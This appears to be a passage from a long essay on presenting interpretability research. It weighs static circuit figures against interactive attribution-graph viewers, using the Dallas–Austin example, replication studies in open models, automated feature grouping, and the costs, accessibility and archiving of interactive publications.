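The overlays were the most popular, and people significantly preferred them to the static versions. Half of the participants said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming. Half also found the counterfactuals overwhelming or confusing. Six menus with two options each gave 2⁶ = 64 possible birds, and one edit could change several parts of the explanation. In 61 of the 72 counterfactual trials, people dealt with this by trying one edit at a time and undoing it before the next.

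Yet 20 of the 24 thought the counterfactuals were useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Six people who had misread a static explanation used the counterfactuals to work out what it meant. Participants' ratings of how well each format helped them understand the model did not differ significantly between any of the formats.

These ratings and comments don't measure how well participants understood the model. Participants also had only about two minutes with each explanation, and some wanted longer. Panigrahi and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, but their three features resemble things circuit readers can do. Pointing at a box in the Dallas diagram to see its features is an overlay, and changing how much of a graph is pruned is a kind of filtering. Suppressing a group of features to see how the model's output changes is a counterfactual, and a graph with dozens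 of groups would allow far more combinations than six menus do.

### An experiment on circuit readers

The experiments so far suggest two guesses about circuit papers. Readers will probably understand the main finding more accurately from a static figure, and they may predict the model's behavior better if they can run interventions. The benefit of an interactive viewer of fixed data is much harder to guess, because the experiments with the clearest gains in comprehension gave people a live model or a chatbot.

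A direct test could randomly assign readers to four versions of the same short article: text alone, text with the authored figure, text with the viewer, and text with both. The text would explain the method but leave out the conclusions, so that readers couldn't just repeat them. The viewer would keep the authors' labels and groups, because without them the test would mostly measure how well readers label features. A fifth group could get static screenshots of the nodes and connections in the viewer. If this group did as well as the viewer group, the extra information would matter more than the ability to click on it.

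Dallas would be a bad example to use. Many people in the field have read about it, and others could guess that the model represents Texas internally. The experimenters would need new circuits, preferably including some where the model does something unexpected. The text-only group's results would then show how much readers can guess, much as the hidden attribute names did for Cheng and colleagues. An open model would be best, because the experimenters could run as many interventions as they needed.

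Dallas is still useful for illustrating the questions:

| Type of question | Example | What a good answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| The main mechanism | Which group of features connects "Dallas" to "say Austin"? | The reader took in the authors' account |
| Something the figure omits | Does any feature make "Austin" less likely? | The reader learned more than the figure contains |
| An unseen intervention | If researchers suppress the Dallas features, will the model still name a state capital? | The reader can use the mechanism to make a prediction |
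| The limits of the finding | Does this graph show how the model answers every question about capitals? | The reader knows how far the evidence goes |

People who had not seen the figure should write some of the questions, to avoid favouring whatever it highlights.

The unseen intervention is the most important question, because a reader can't answer it by remembering a label. The experimenters would run the interventions beforehand and keep the results out of the article. Readers would then divide 100% between several possible outcomes. A standard way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score,

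*S* = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the reader gave to outcome *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. With three options, a reader who gives 70% to the correct one and 20% and 10% to the others scores 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. Someone who has no idea and gives each a third scores 0.67. Readers who are confidently wrong do worse still, so the score would also reveal whether a format makes people feel surer than they should.

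Everyone would first practise with the viewer on a different graph for perhaps fifteen minutes. They would then have twenty minutes with the article, about twice as long as a trained reader needs to find a graph's key mechanisms. The time limit would stop one group from doing better just by studying longer. A second round without the limit could show how much longer people choose to spend with the viewer and whether they learn more as a result.

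Readers should answer the questions once from memory and again with the article in front of them. The first answers would show what they had understood, and the second how well they could find information in the article. An interactive viewer might help only with finding information, but that would still be valuable to a researcher who wants to look up a particular connection.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Interaction improved scores in Cheng and colleagues' quiz by roughly 0.8 standard deviations, judging from their published figures. A viewer that can't run the model might plausibly help half as much. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the experimenters would need about

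*n* = 15.7 / 0.4² ≈ 98

people in each group, or nearly 400 for the four main versions. It would be difficult to find that many readers who know enough about language models. Experimenters could manage with fewer if each person read several articles about different circuits, in a different version each time, as Shao and colleagues' participants did with charts. They should also recruit some interpretability researchers and some people from outside the field, and report the results separately, since a viewer could easily help one group and confuse the other.

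## Can a viewer let readers check the authors' claims?

A viewer that few people open could still make a circuit paper more reliable for everyone who reads it. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A circuit diagram depends on the researchers' choices. They pick the example, group the features by hand and write the labels.
2. A viewer gives readers the material behind those choices, such as the passages of text behind a label.
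3. A few readers know enough to find mistakes in this material and care enough to look.
4. Those readers report the mistakes, and the corrections also help people who never opened the viewer.

If the argument is right, one careful reader can be enough, so it hardly matters that most readers don't click. Its first two steps are true of the Dallas diagram and its viewer. The other two depend on what readers do, and a good example comes from a newspaper.

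### How readers corrected the New York Times

Gregor Aisch, the graphics editor behind the 85% figure, describes the case in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics*. The Times published charts of election results from 20 European countries, with red bars for right-wing and far-right parties. Readers could see the trend without touching anything, but Aisch's team added tooltips, small boxes that showed a party's name and vote share when a reader pointed at the chart. Enthusiastic readers in many countries then checked the party affiliations and results, and the Times had to make a "sad record number of corrections". Aisch is sure nobody would have found the errors without the tooltips.

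He doesn't say how many corrections there were, and some of the errors may have been in the tooltips. But his explanation is plausible, because an unnamed red bar implies that some party belongs on the right, and a reader can't easily dispute that without knowing which party it is.

These readers could compare the chart with independent information, because they know the parties in their own country and can look up the official results. Nobody has this kind of knowledge about a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reader of the Dallas graph can check whether the "Texas" label fits the passages and whether an arrow reflects a strong positive connection, but both checks compare one part of Anthropic's data with another. The reader could catch a careless label this way, but would probably miss a fault in the method that produced the data.

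Another of Aisch's examples let readers come closer to testing a method. During the 2016 Republican primaries, the Times published a calculator that simulated 100 random outcomes using each state's rules for allocating delegates. Readers could move sliders to try their own scenarios, and Aisch saw this as a way for them to test the newspaper's simulation. The published circuit viewer gives readers no equivalent way to test the method behind it.

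### Why the best examples are not enough

Labels are the easiest part of a circuit diagram for readers to check. Passages in the viewer that activate a feature weakly are as important for this as those that activate it most strongly, because a feature often responds to several unrelated things when it is weakly active, as Ameisen and colleagues note.

Suppose a hypothetical feature's activity ranges from 0 to 10. The passages where it exceeds 8 are all about Texas, but those where it is around 3 are about cattle, deserts or oil. If its activity is 3 on the Dallas prompt, a reader who sees only the top passages will accept the label "Texas" on the wrong evidence.

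Top examples can mislead in another way, which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered in an early language model. They looked for the sentences that activated individual neurons most strongly and repeated the search in several collections of text. Many neurons showed a clear pattern in each collection, but not always the same pattern. The top sentences for neuron 221 seemed at first to be about the meanings of song titles. In a collection of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they had nothing to do with song titles. The researchers blamed this partly on the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly on the collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write. They advised others to use more than one. (Adam Pearce, one of the researchers, later worked on the attribution-graph papers.)

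Sampling passages from across a feature's range helps with the first problem but not this one, because the weaker and stronger passages come from the same collection.

Even a representative set of passages shows only what activates a feature, and the feature may do something unexpected once it is active. Goodfire's researchers found an example in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early open model, the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which it should complete with a number above 11. One influential feature was most active on the later years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals, so "greater than" looked like a good label for it.

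The researchers then changed the starting year and measured which endings the feature promoted. It favoured large numbers, especially those above 60, regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after a war that began in 1790. A reader who had only the passages would have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion. The researchers aren't sure why the passages and the measurements disagree. One possibility they mention is that the measurements isolate a single feature, whereas the passages show it working alongside all the others.

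In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise feature displays for what they call locality bias. A typical display highlights the token where a feature is active and lists the tokens it directly promotes, as if these were enough to explain the feature. In their tests on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. In later layers, neurons depended increasingly on text further back, which readers would miss if they looked only at the words around the highlight.

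### What the viewer inherits from the method

A reader could confirm every label and arrow in the Dallas diagram and still be wrong about Claude, because every feature in the viewer belongs to the replacement model. The viewer's graph is also already pruned and includes many of the researchers' labels.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the critique that demonstrated the problem on a toy logical task, also reports preliminary evidence from real language models. It compares replacement models whose features contribute to all later layers, like Anthropic's, with ones whose features contribute to a single layer. The two kinds sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Researchers could build a viewer for either kind, but readers couldn't tell from it which circuit was closer to the original model's mechanism. Anthropic's researchers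 also studied the problem in a toy network that computes absolute values, and they agree that a replacement can use a different mechanism from the original.

Addition may be a real example. Lindsey and colleagues, in their report with other organisations, cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show "lookup table" features, which each respond to a particular combination of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They suggest that the replacement model breaks up the helix because its training rewards preserving information but not shape. A reader could go through every passage in an addition graph without suspecting that the helix existed.

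The viewer also covers only the prompts the researchers chose to publish. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published examples a biased sample and present them as evidence that a mechanism occurs in some cases. This is fair, but readers can't use the viewer to find out what went wrong with the other three quarters. A mechanism that looks typical in the paper might be typical only of prompts the method handles well.

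The Times faced a milder version of this problem when it had more charts than would fit on a page. Aisch's team followed a fixed rule, showing the first poll after the start of each president's term, and then let readers browse the whole dataset. Circuit researchers could similarly list prompts in advance, trace all of them and publish every graph, including those they couldn't explain.

### How a large graph can support a false story

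Hundreds of nodes give readers plenty to check, but also many chances to find what they expect. Suppose someone wrongly believes that the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of country music. If the graph has 200 features, and each has a 2% chance of looking musical by coincidence, the chance that at least one looks musical is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The 2% is invented, and real features are not independent, but a reader who searches a big enough graph for support for a claim will usually find some. With so many edges, the musical feature may well connect to "say Austin" too.

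An experiment in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* suggests that a description can partly fit even a meaningless group of features. Patel, Zhang and Hu grouped features from the same graph at random and had a language model describe each group. A language model was then given the description and ten features, only one of which came from the group, and had to pick that one. It was right 22% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For groups that people had made, it was right 67% of the time.

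Researchers can protect themselves by making predictions that could fail. Lindsey and colleagues did this by fixing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions. Before opening the graph, a reader can do part of this by writing down which features an explanation requires and which would count against it. But the strongest test is an intervention, and people outside Anthropic can't run one on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

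### What outside researchers have found

Two months after the attribution-graph papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of *circuit-tracer*. Outside researchers have since tested several of the published findings, mostly by running new experiments on other models rather than using the released Claude graphs.

The Dallas finding has held up well. A graph of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, shows "Texas" features leading to "say Austin" features, as well as the direct path from Dallas to Austin. The report describing this graph has some Anthropic authors, so it is not a fully independent check. Arora and colleagues found a similar route in Llama 3.1 8B. Their evidence is more independent because they traced the model's own neurons instead of the features of a trained replacement model.

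Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to choose its rhyme at the last moment. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model sometimes doesn't plan or their method sometimes misses the plan.

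Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) write in *What's the plan?* that these findings "cannot be independently reproduced" because the model is proprietary and the method is complex. They tested the idea in 23 open models with a simpler technique. For each pair of rhymes, they subtracted the average internal activity at the end of lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with the other. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activity at a single token near the end of the first line.

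In one example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "night", it instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The middle of the line changed to suit the new ending, as it should if the model plans ahead. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in every model they tested, including those with only a billion parameters.

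In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) got a different result when they gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They set two conditions for planning. A feature had to promote a later word, and suppressing the feature early had to remove that word and change the next word and at least one other word before it. No feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seemed to have improvised.

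The two groups may have reached different conclusions about small models because Nainani and colleagues looked for features that represented one particular word, whereas Maar and colleagues shifted all of the model's activity at one token towards a family of rhymes. If a model prepared for a rhyme without settling on a word, only Maar and colleagues' method would detect it. Model size may also matter. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which Ameisen co-wrote, uses attribution graphs to study the question in open models and links planning to larger models.

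Models also differ in where they keep the plan. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, interventions on the planned word worked only at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most of the open models it tested, including versions of Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters, rely on the last word of the first line instead. They do this even though the line break also contains information about the rhyme.

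This doesn't contradict the published account of Claude, because these are different models. But another model may write the same kind of couplet in another way, so readers should draw narrower conclusions from the Claude diagram. They could not have learned this by studying the Claude graph more closely.

Goodfire's replication could be compared with a known mechanism. In 2023 Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire's features behaved differently. Two of the most influential favoured large numbers whatever the starting year was, and another affected the answer only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. Lindsey and colleagues later suggested that replacement models tend to produce such narrow features because of their training. Goodfire published its graph in a viewer built with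 Anthropic's open code, but the discrepancy was found through measurements on about a hundred extra prompts.

### Automatic grouping

Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically in 2025 but found no method good enough. An automatic method would have been more convenient, and also more transparent, because outsiders can't repeat a researcher's judgement the way they can repeat an automatic procedure. Several teams have since had better results with automatic grouping.

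Patel and colleagues use the most direct approach. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature after reading five passages and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups that don't seem useful. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. In two of the other three cases, it missed relevant features in the pruned graph, and in the third, the graph had none. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely.

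GPT-5 mini had access to the prompt and the model's likely answers, so it may have formed a "Texas" group partly because Texas was an expected part of the explanation. A human researcher would have the same expectation. The interventions show that the groups matter to the answer, but they would not reveal an important but unexpected group that GPT-5 mini left out. The method also did poorly on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show how the model adds.

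*ADAG* groups neurons by what they do and uses language models only to describe the results. For each prompt, Arora and colleagues measure how much a neuron depends on each input token and how much it contributes to each likely output. They compare two neurons on both measures and combine the two similarities, *a* for inputs and *c* for outputs, as

*s* = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*),

after setting any negative similarity to zero. This is high only when both are high. Two neurons with *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1 get a score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give them 0.5. The formula therefore tends to separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions.

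When Arora and colleagues applied this to the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off another group, which suppresses the names of southern capitals, raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Anthropic's hand-made Dallas diagram had left out a feature that makes "Austin" less likely. An automatic method doesn't choose parts for how well they fit a story, so it can keep parts like this that a person would drop. Arora and colleagues still chose the number of groups, 64, by hand and drew only the 50 strongest connections.

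Both projects compared their results with human work:

| What a language model had to do | Human version | Automatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a group's feature out of ten, from the group's description (Patel and colleagues) | 67% correct | 83% correct |
| Pick five passages that activate a group out of ten (Patel and colleagues) | 82% correct | 82% correct |
| Predict which input tokens matter to a group (Arora and colleagues) | 0.78 correlation | 0.77 correlation |
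| Predict how a group affects the outputs (Arora and colleagues) | 0.65 correlation | 0.81 correlation |

The first two rows compare different groupings, using an automatic version with groups of roughly similar size. The last two compare descriptions of the same hand-made groups. The automatic descriptions had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of 20 attempts for each group. Language models also did all the scoring, and they might work better with wording from other language models. Still, automatic grouping and labelling now seem at least as good as human work on simple factual questions, whereas Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable in 2025.

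These scores measure whether a group is coherent and easy to describe, but a coherent group can still be unimportant. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* includes a useful control for this. Its method groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts, then suppresses the features labelled with one place and amplifies those labelled with another. For comparison, the researchers also intervene on features chosen without the labels but with the same total influence in the graph. If both interventions changed the answer equally well, the labels would not have helped identify which features to change.

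Researchers have also started using language models to search graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked GPT-5.4 to rate how interesting each one was. They read the ten it rated highest themselves and found two worth reporting. In one, the model was completing "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the sentence doesn't mention water, and the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River".

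GPT-5.4 was looking for surprises, and neither project used a language model to look for mistakes in a published circuit diagram. The same tools could probably be adapted so that an AI agent opens every box in a diagram, compares the labels with the passages, and lists strong connections that the authors left out. This would cost little, since grouping the features of a 585-feature graph costs about 60 cents, while a person needs one to two hours to annotate a graph. The third step of the transparency argument would then no longer depend on finding a few patient readers. But the agent would be reading the same pruned graph of the same replacement model, so it would still need access to the original model to test whatever it found.

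## What does each format cost to make, keep working and read?

Most of the work on an authored static figure comes before publication. An interactive graphic also takes work to build, and afterwards somebody has to keep its code, data and web address working for as long as people want to use it. Reading can take extra effort too, for example when a graphic doesn't fit on a phone or a slide.

### When a fixed figure runs out of room

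A machine-learning researcher frankly discusses the effort it takes to make, maintain and read these formats in the blog post *The Microsite as Interactive Publication* (2026). The post describes a small website that accompanies a paper on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose. The paper's main result was a scatter plot of a measurement called stable rank, which behaved differently in six parts of the network. In a static figure, showing only one part would have been misleading, overlaying all six would have been unreadable, and six separate panels would have been too small to read in the space available.

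The website has a menu, written in about 200 lines of code, that filters the plot by part of the network. With it, readers can see that the difference between two training methods is concentrated in particular parts. The researcher writes that this changed what the project could claim.

Two other widgets were probably not worth building. One showed a curve changing during training, which a careful reader could work out from tables in the appendix. The other was a set of small charts side by side, which work well on paper. The researcher's rule is to build a widget only if it shows a specific claim that a static figure couldn't show in the same space. This is a good rule for presenting results, but it is too strict for a viewer that lets readers look for things the authors didn't claim.

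The number of fixed figures needed grows quickly when readers might want to see combinations. The Dallas diagram has six groups of features, and researchers could suppress or leave alone each one, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible diagrams. At six to a page, they would fill eleven pages. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group at a time and published five results, so none of their figures shows what happens when two groups are suppressed together.

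### What authoring tools save

Few people can write, design and program well enough to make an interactive article alone. Conlen and Hohman, in *Launching the Parametric Press*, describe a digital magazine they started in 2019 partly to get around this. They received 34 proposals and published six articles, by authors who ranged from professional software developers to people who had never written code. The authors submitted ideas instead of finished pieces, and the editors helped with the programming and design. The issue took about three months to make. Each author received $500 to $1,000, which doesn't cover the editors' work.

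Better tools can replace some of that help. Conlen tested Idyll Studio, a point-and-click editor for interactive articles, on 18 people. Everyone completed the basic tasks, but five of the less technical participants couldn't do any of the advanced ones. They were comfortable with a formula like "dogAge * 7", which converts a dog's age into human years, but some got lost when they had to put a variable into the longer specification for a chart.

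Authors often need the same graphic in several formats. One practitioner Conlen interviewed had made a visualization three times, in JavaScript for the web, in a Python notebook and as a picture for a report, and called this "a huge pain". Conlen's answer was Fidyll, a language in which authors write an article once. They divide it into scenes, each with a graphic, and into stages, each with text and settings for the graphic. Fidyll turns the article into a scrolling web page, a slideshow, a video, a PDF and a web page with little motion. The PDF shows the graphic at every stage and has an appendix with the other states that readers could have reached using the controls.

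Conlen made three articles with Fidyll and counted the lines that were not article text. He compared that count with the number of lines needed to write the static, slideshow and scrolling versions separately in Idyll.

| Subject of the article | Lines in Fidyll | Lines in Idyll, three versions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster statistical algorithm | 320 | 3,337 | 90% |
| A model of climate policy | 95 | 540 | 82% |
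| Voting in the US Congress | 90 | 941 | 90% |

For authors who want only one version, the savings were between 33% and 82%, with a median of 57%. These figures probably overstate how much time Fidyll saves, because they leave out the code for the graphics and nobody had yet watched other people use the language. In a circuit paper, the viewer is the graphic that takes the most work to build, so a language like Fidyll would help mostly with the rest of the paper. Authors can avoid much of the work of building a viewer by reusing Anthropic's open code or publishing their graphs on Neuronpedia.

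*Living Papers*, by Heer, Conlen and colleagues, applies the same idea to academic articles. Authors write in Markdown, a simple format for plain text, and get a web page, a PDF and a structured version that other programs can read. The software converts interactive parts into still images for the PDF, and authors can write separate material for each format when the conversion isn't good enough. The researchers demonstrated it on several articles, including their own paper, but did not measure how much time it saved.

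### What AI coding tools have changed

Language models now write whole interactive pages, so much of the programming takes little effort. When Conlen built Fidyll in 2021, he tried using a language model just to shorten an article's text for slides, and the results were poor.

Tang, Lan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ViviDoc* that an interactive article often takes days or weeks to make by hand. In their system, a user names a topic and a language model drafts a plan for the text and graphics. The user can edit the plan and choose a style. Other AI agents then write and check the page, and the user can ask for changes in a chat. The researchers added these steps because a model working alone has to guess what the user wants, and the user can't see or correct the guesses until the page is finished.

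Their example is a page about π. The plan lists the variables (a radius between 0.5 and 5, and the measurements that follow from it), what to draw, what happens when the reader drags the slider, and what the reader should notice, which is that the circumference divided by the diameter stays at about 3.14 whatever the radius. Writing the code for such a page is now easy, and most of the remaining judgement goes into deciding what the reader should notice. For the Dallas example, someone would have to choose the route through Texas, the direct route or both.

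Twelve people who tried ViviDoc rated it 5.0 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.58 for satisfaction with the results. The ratings don't show how many hours it saved. ViviDoc's final agent checks only that the page's code is valid and that every planned part is there, so it could approve a wrong explanation.

Judging the quality of the interaction is harder to automate. For *Evaluating Interactivity*, Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) collected 2,497 AI-generated explorable explanations of 127 computer science concepts. For each page, a language model listed the states a reader could reach and the actions that led from one to another. The researchers then compared this map with an ideal one that experts had designed or checked, and tested the resulting scores against people's ratings of 166 pages.

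In a balanced sample, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings of interactivity, compared with 0.53 for scores from a model that judges images. For unit tests, which check whether pieces of code work as intended, the correlation was −0.60, so pages that passed more tests tended to get worse ratings. But in a second sample, which the researchers call biased, the correlation for their method fell to 0.21, too low to rule out chance. Most of the six models that made the pages were also small or old. The best models of late 2026 should make much better pages, but scoring them would still be a problem.

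An interactive version of a research paper also has to behave as the paper describes. *PaperVoyager* (2026) presents an AI agent that turns papers into interactive websites and tests it on 19 papers that experts had already converted by hand. One of the three criteria in the test is whether the website's behaviour is consistent with the paper. A demonstration can easily look right and still follow a slightly different rule from the paper's.

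*Explorable Proofs* (2026) reduces this risk for mathematics. A language model translates a written proof into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and readers can then work through the steps with their own examples. A study with 16 people found possible advantages for readers. The values shown at each step come from running the Lean code, so the language model can't simply make them up. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean version states the same theorem as the written one. Circuit viewers can have a similar safeguard if they take every number from the computed graph, whether a person or a language model wrote the interface.

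A coding agent can now write a 200-line widget like the scatter plot in minutes. None of these studies compares the total time researchers need to publish an interactive paper with and without AI, so the total time saved is uncertain. It is probably large for people who couldn't program before, and smaller for a team that already has a working viewer and spends most of its time choosing examples and checking labels.

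### Why interactive pages stop working

A PDF from ten years ago will almost certainly open today. An interactive page of the same age depends on scripts, data files and sometimes a server, and it can fail if any of them does. The researcher who built the fine-tuning website expected a site made with a popular web framework in 2026 to have broken dependencies by 2028, and therefore used plain data files and simple scripts, assuming that nobody would maintain the site.

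Another common problem is relying on files on other people's servers. The template for the ICLR conference's machine learning blog posts advises authors not to link to images hosted elsewhere because the links can break. Distill's *Zoom In* has this weakness, since its links to individual neurons lead to a Google storage service outside the journal's site. Those pages could disappear while the article remains, leaving readers unable to look beyond its figures.

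The Parametric Press tried to prevent such losses by offering an archive file at the top of every article. The file is in a standard format called WARC, short for Web ARChive, and works roughly like this:

1. Recording software opens the article in a browser.
2. It saves everything the browser receives, including the text, images, scripts and data.
3. A reader later opens the file in a playback program.
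4. Whenever the page requests something, the program supplies the saved copy instead of going to the internet.

The scripts in an archived page still run, so readers can use its graphics after the original website has gone. But the archive contains only what the browser received during the recording. If a circuit viewer fetches a feature's passages only when a reader clicks on that feature, the recording has to include a click on every feature to save all the passages. An archive also can't preserve a calculation that happens on a server, such as Neuronpedia generating a new graph.

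Large collections of features are harder to keep than single graphs. Suppose, for illustration, that the passages and other details for one feature take up 20 kilobytes. A graph with 300 features would need 6 megabytes, no more than a few photographs. All 30 million features in the largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku would need 600 gigabytes. A publisher could reasonably promise to keep the graph's data forever, but may hesitate to promise the same for the full collection.

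OpenAI's Microscope, released in 2020, was an early large viewer. OpenAI described it as a collection of visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight image-recognition models. The Next Web (2020) quoted the company as saying that the models had hundreds of thousands of neurons and that making everything work smoothly was harder than expected. The announcement still linked to Microscope in August 2026, but that doesn't prove the viewer works. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of Microscope or of Distill's older graphics, though one would help anyone deciding how to build a new viewer.

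Some authors preserve only a record of the interaction. A librarian in Conlen's interviews had seen students spend a semester on an interactive project and then struggle to preserve it. The librarian suggested recording a video of the project in use, with a transcript that explains the reasons for the authors' choices.

### Why reviewers still get a PDF

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *!nteractivesPub* that earlier research has repeatedly found peer review, archiving and the rewards authors get for their work to be bigger obstacles to interactive papers than technology. Heer and colleagues also suspect that publishing procedures designed for print are a major reason new formats haven't caught on.

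Reviewers can open a PDF on any computer and know they are all seeing the same thing. An interactive submission takes more work to set up. Distill asked authors to give its reviewing account access to their code so the editors could build the article and put an unlisted draft online. If the review is anonymous, authors also have to keep their names out of the code and the web address.

Fixed documents are also easier to post as preprints and to cite. Machine-learning researchers usually post papers on arXiv, which distributes PDFs and static web pages and keeps each version. Another researcher can cite a numbered figure in a specific version and expect readers to find it. To cite something in a viewer, the researcher needs a link that records which nodes were selected and how the graph was pruned, and that still works after the publisher updates the viewer.

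An editor from Wang and her colleagues at MIT lets authors put videos, games and other interactive material into a web version of a paper without programming. It also produces an ordinary PDF, with a QR code in place of each interactive part. This satisfies journals that require PDFs, but a QR code is useless if the material it links to disappears.

The MIT researchers tested both versions on 16 people. Web readers opened about two of the three kinds of material (text and figures, videos, and demonstrations), while PDF readers, who had to follow links or scan codes, opened about 1.2. The study is small, but it suggests that readers use material less when they have to leave the page to find it.

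The web readers also rated their understanding higher, at 4.24 out of 5 compared with 3.87. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but a standard test on the published averages and standard deviations, with eight people in each group, gives a *p*-value of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance.

Another 16 people tried writing with the editor. On average, they rated the workload 51 out of 100, compared with 68 for an editor similar to LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use. They all received ready-made videos and demonstrations, so the ratings don't include the work of making the interactive parts. Some may also have just found LaTeX harder to use.

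### Screen readers, slides and search engines

A format that helps some readers can exclude others. Circuit viewers and many other interactive graphics are awkward to use on phones. People who are blind or have low vision often use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud. Heer and colleagues report that accessibility researchers strongly prefer web pages to PDFs, because labels in a web page's code can identify headings, captions and links for a screen reader.

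This advantage doesn't automatically extend to the graphics. Conlen notes that interactive graphics need extra development to work with screen readers, and may not help visually impaired people even then. Attribution graphs are a particular problem when information appears only if the reader hovers over a node with a mouse. A plain list of each node's label, inputs and outputs would be easier to use, though long. An authored figure with six boxes and their arrows can be described in a few sentences.

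Animation can also exclude people, because pages that move as the reader scrolls give some readers motion sickness. Fidyll's low-motion version replaces animations with a series of still pictures but keeps the controls.

Interactive graphics also lose a lot in print. Conlen's university required a PDF of his dissertation, which includes material from an interactive article. One caption describes a feature of the interactive version, where readers can click any point to hear a different bird's chirp. Other authors leave such graphics out. A machine-learning researcher Conlen interviewed had worked on a clickable map for the web but couldn't find a way to make it easy to navigate in print.

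Speakers have similar trouble with slides. Conlen's interviewees pasted in screenshots and added notes, or recorded short videos. For a circuit paper, a speaker can copy the authored diagram onto a slide, but a screenshot of the full graph would be illegible from most of the room. Many more people are therefore likely to see the simplified figure than the interactive viewer, and most of them won't see what the figure leaves out.

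More and more people find research through search engines and language models, which may receive a page's text without its graphics. Many interactive viewers load their data with a script after the page opens, so a program that doesn't run the script will miss every node label that isn't also in the text. Extracting a PDF's contents automatically is also difficult and error-prone, according to Heer and colleagues. Labels in a figure can be lost if the figure is stored as an image.

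An AI agent that can find the viewer's data file can read the exact value of every edge, which it cannot recover from a diagram whose arrows have no numbers.

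## How can one publication combine a figure and a viewer?

By the time a circuit paper comes out, its authors know which features support the claim, and readers mainly need those few. Readers can also use the viewer that Ameisen and colleagues published, but it was designed for research rather than explanation, so it has to show every feature that might matter.

Andy Matuschak, a designer who researches tools for thinking and learning, argued in 2020 that powerful representations were invented for doing research, not for spreading it. If he is right, that may help explain why newcomers struggle with attribution graphs. Researchers who use a notation every day put up with its awkwardness because it lets them do something new, but someone who spends twenty minutes with a paper gets little of that benefit.

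Bret Victor wrote in a journal entry published by his research lab, Dynamicland (2016), that teaching illustrations can be toys because nobody intends them to stand up to scrutiny. His example was the kind of cartoon that misrepresents molecules by showing two of them swoop in from nowhere and happen to find each other. A circuit paper needs a picture that beginners can follow and evidence that sceptics can examine, and the same graphic rarely serves both purposes well.

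### When interaction is a burden

Victor is best known for interactive documents, but his essay *Magic Ink* (2006) argues that interaction is usually a burden. The essay is mostly about software that people use to learn something, such as when the next train leaves. Matuschak, in *Interaction is a cost center in interface design*, calls interaction a tax on the user and quotes three of Victor's objections: people have to know what they want before they can ask for it, they have to learn how to operate the software, and they can get lost, whereas in a book only the open page changes.

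All of these objections apply to a circuit viewer. A reader who has never heard that some features make "Austin" less likely has no reason to look for such features. The reader also has to learn a keyboard shortcut to pin a node, and after a dozen clicks may not be able to get back to the graph described in the paper.

Victor thought interaction suited software for making things, such as a drawing program. This helps explain why the same viewer works better for researchers than for readers. Researchers use it to make a circuit diagram by pinning, grouping and labelling nodes. Those steps delay readers, who want to know what the researchers found.

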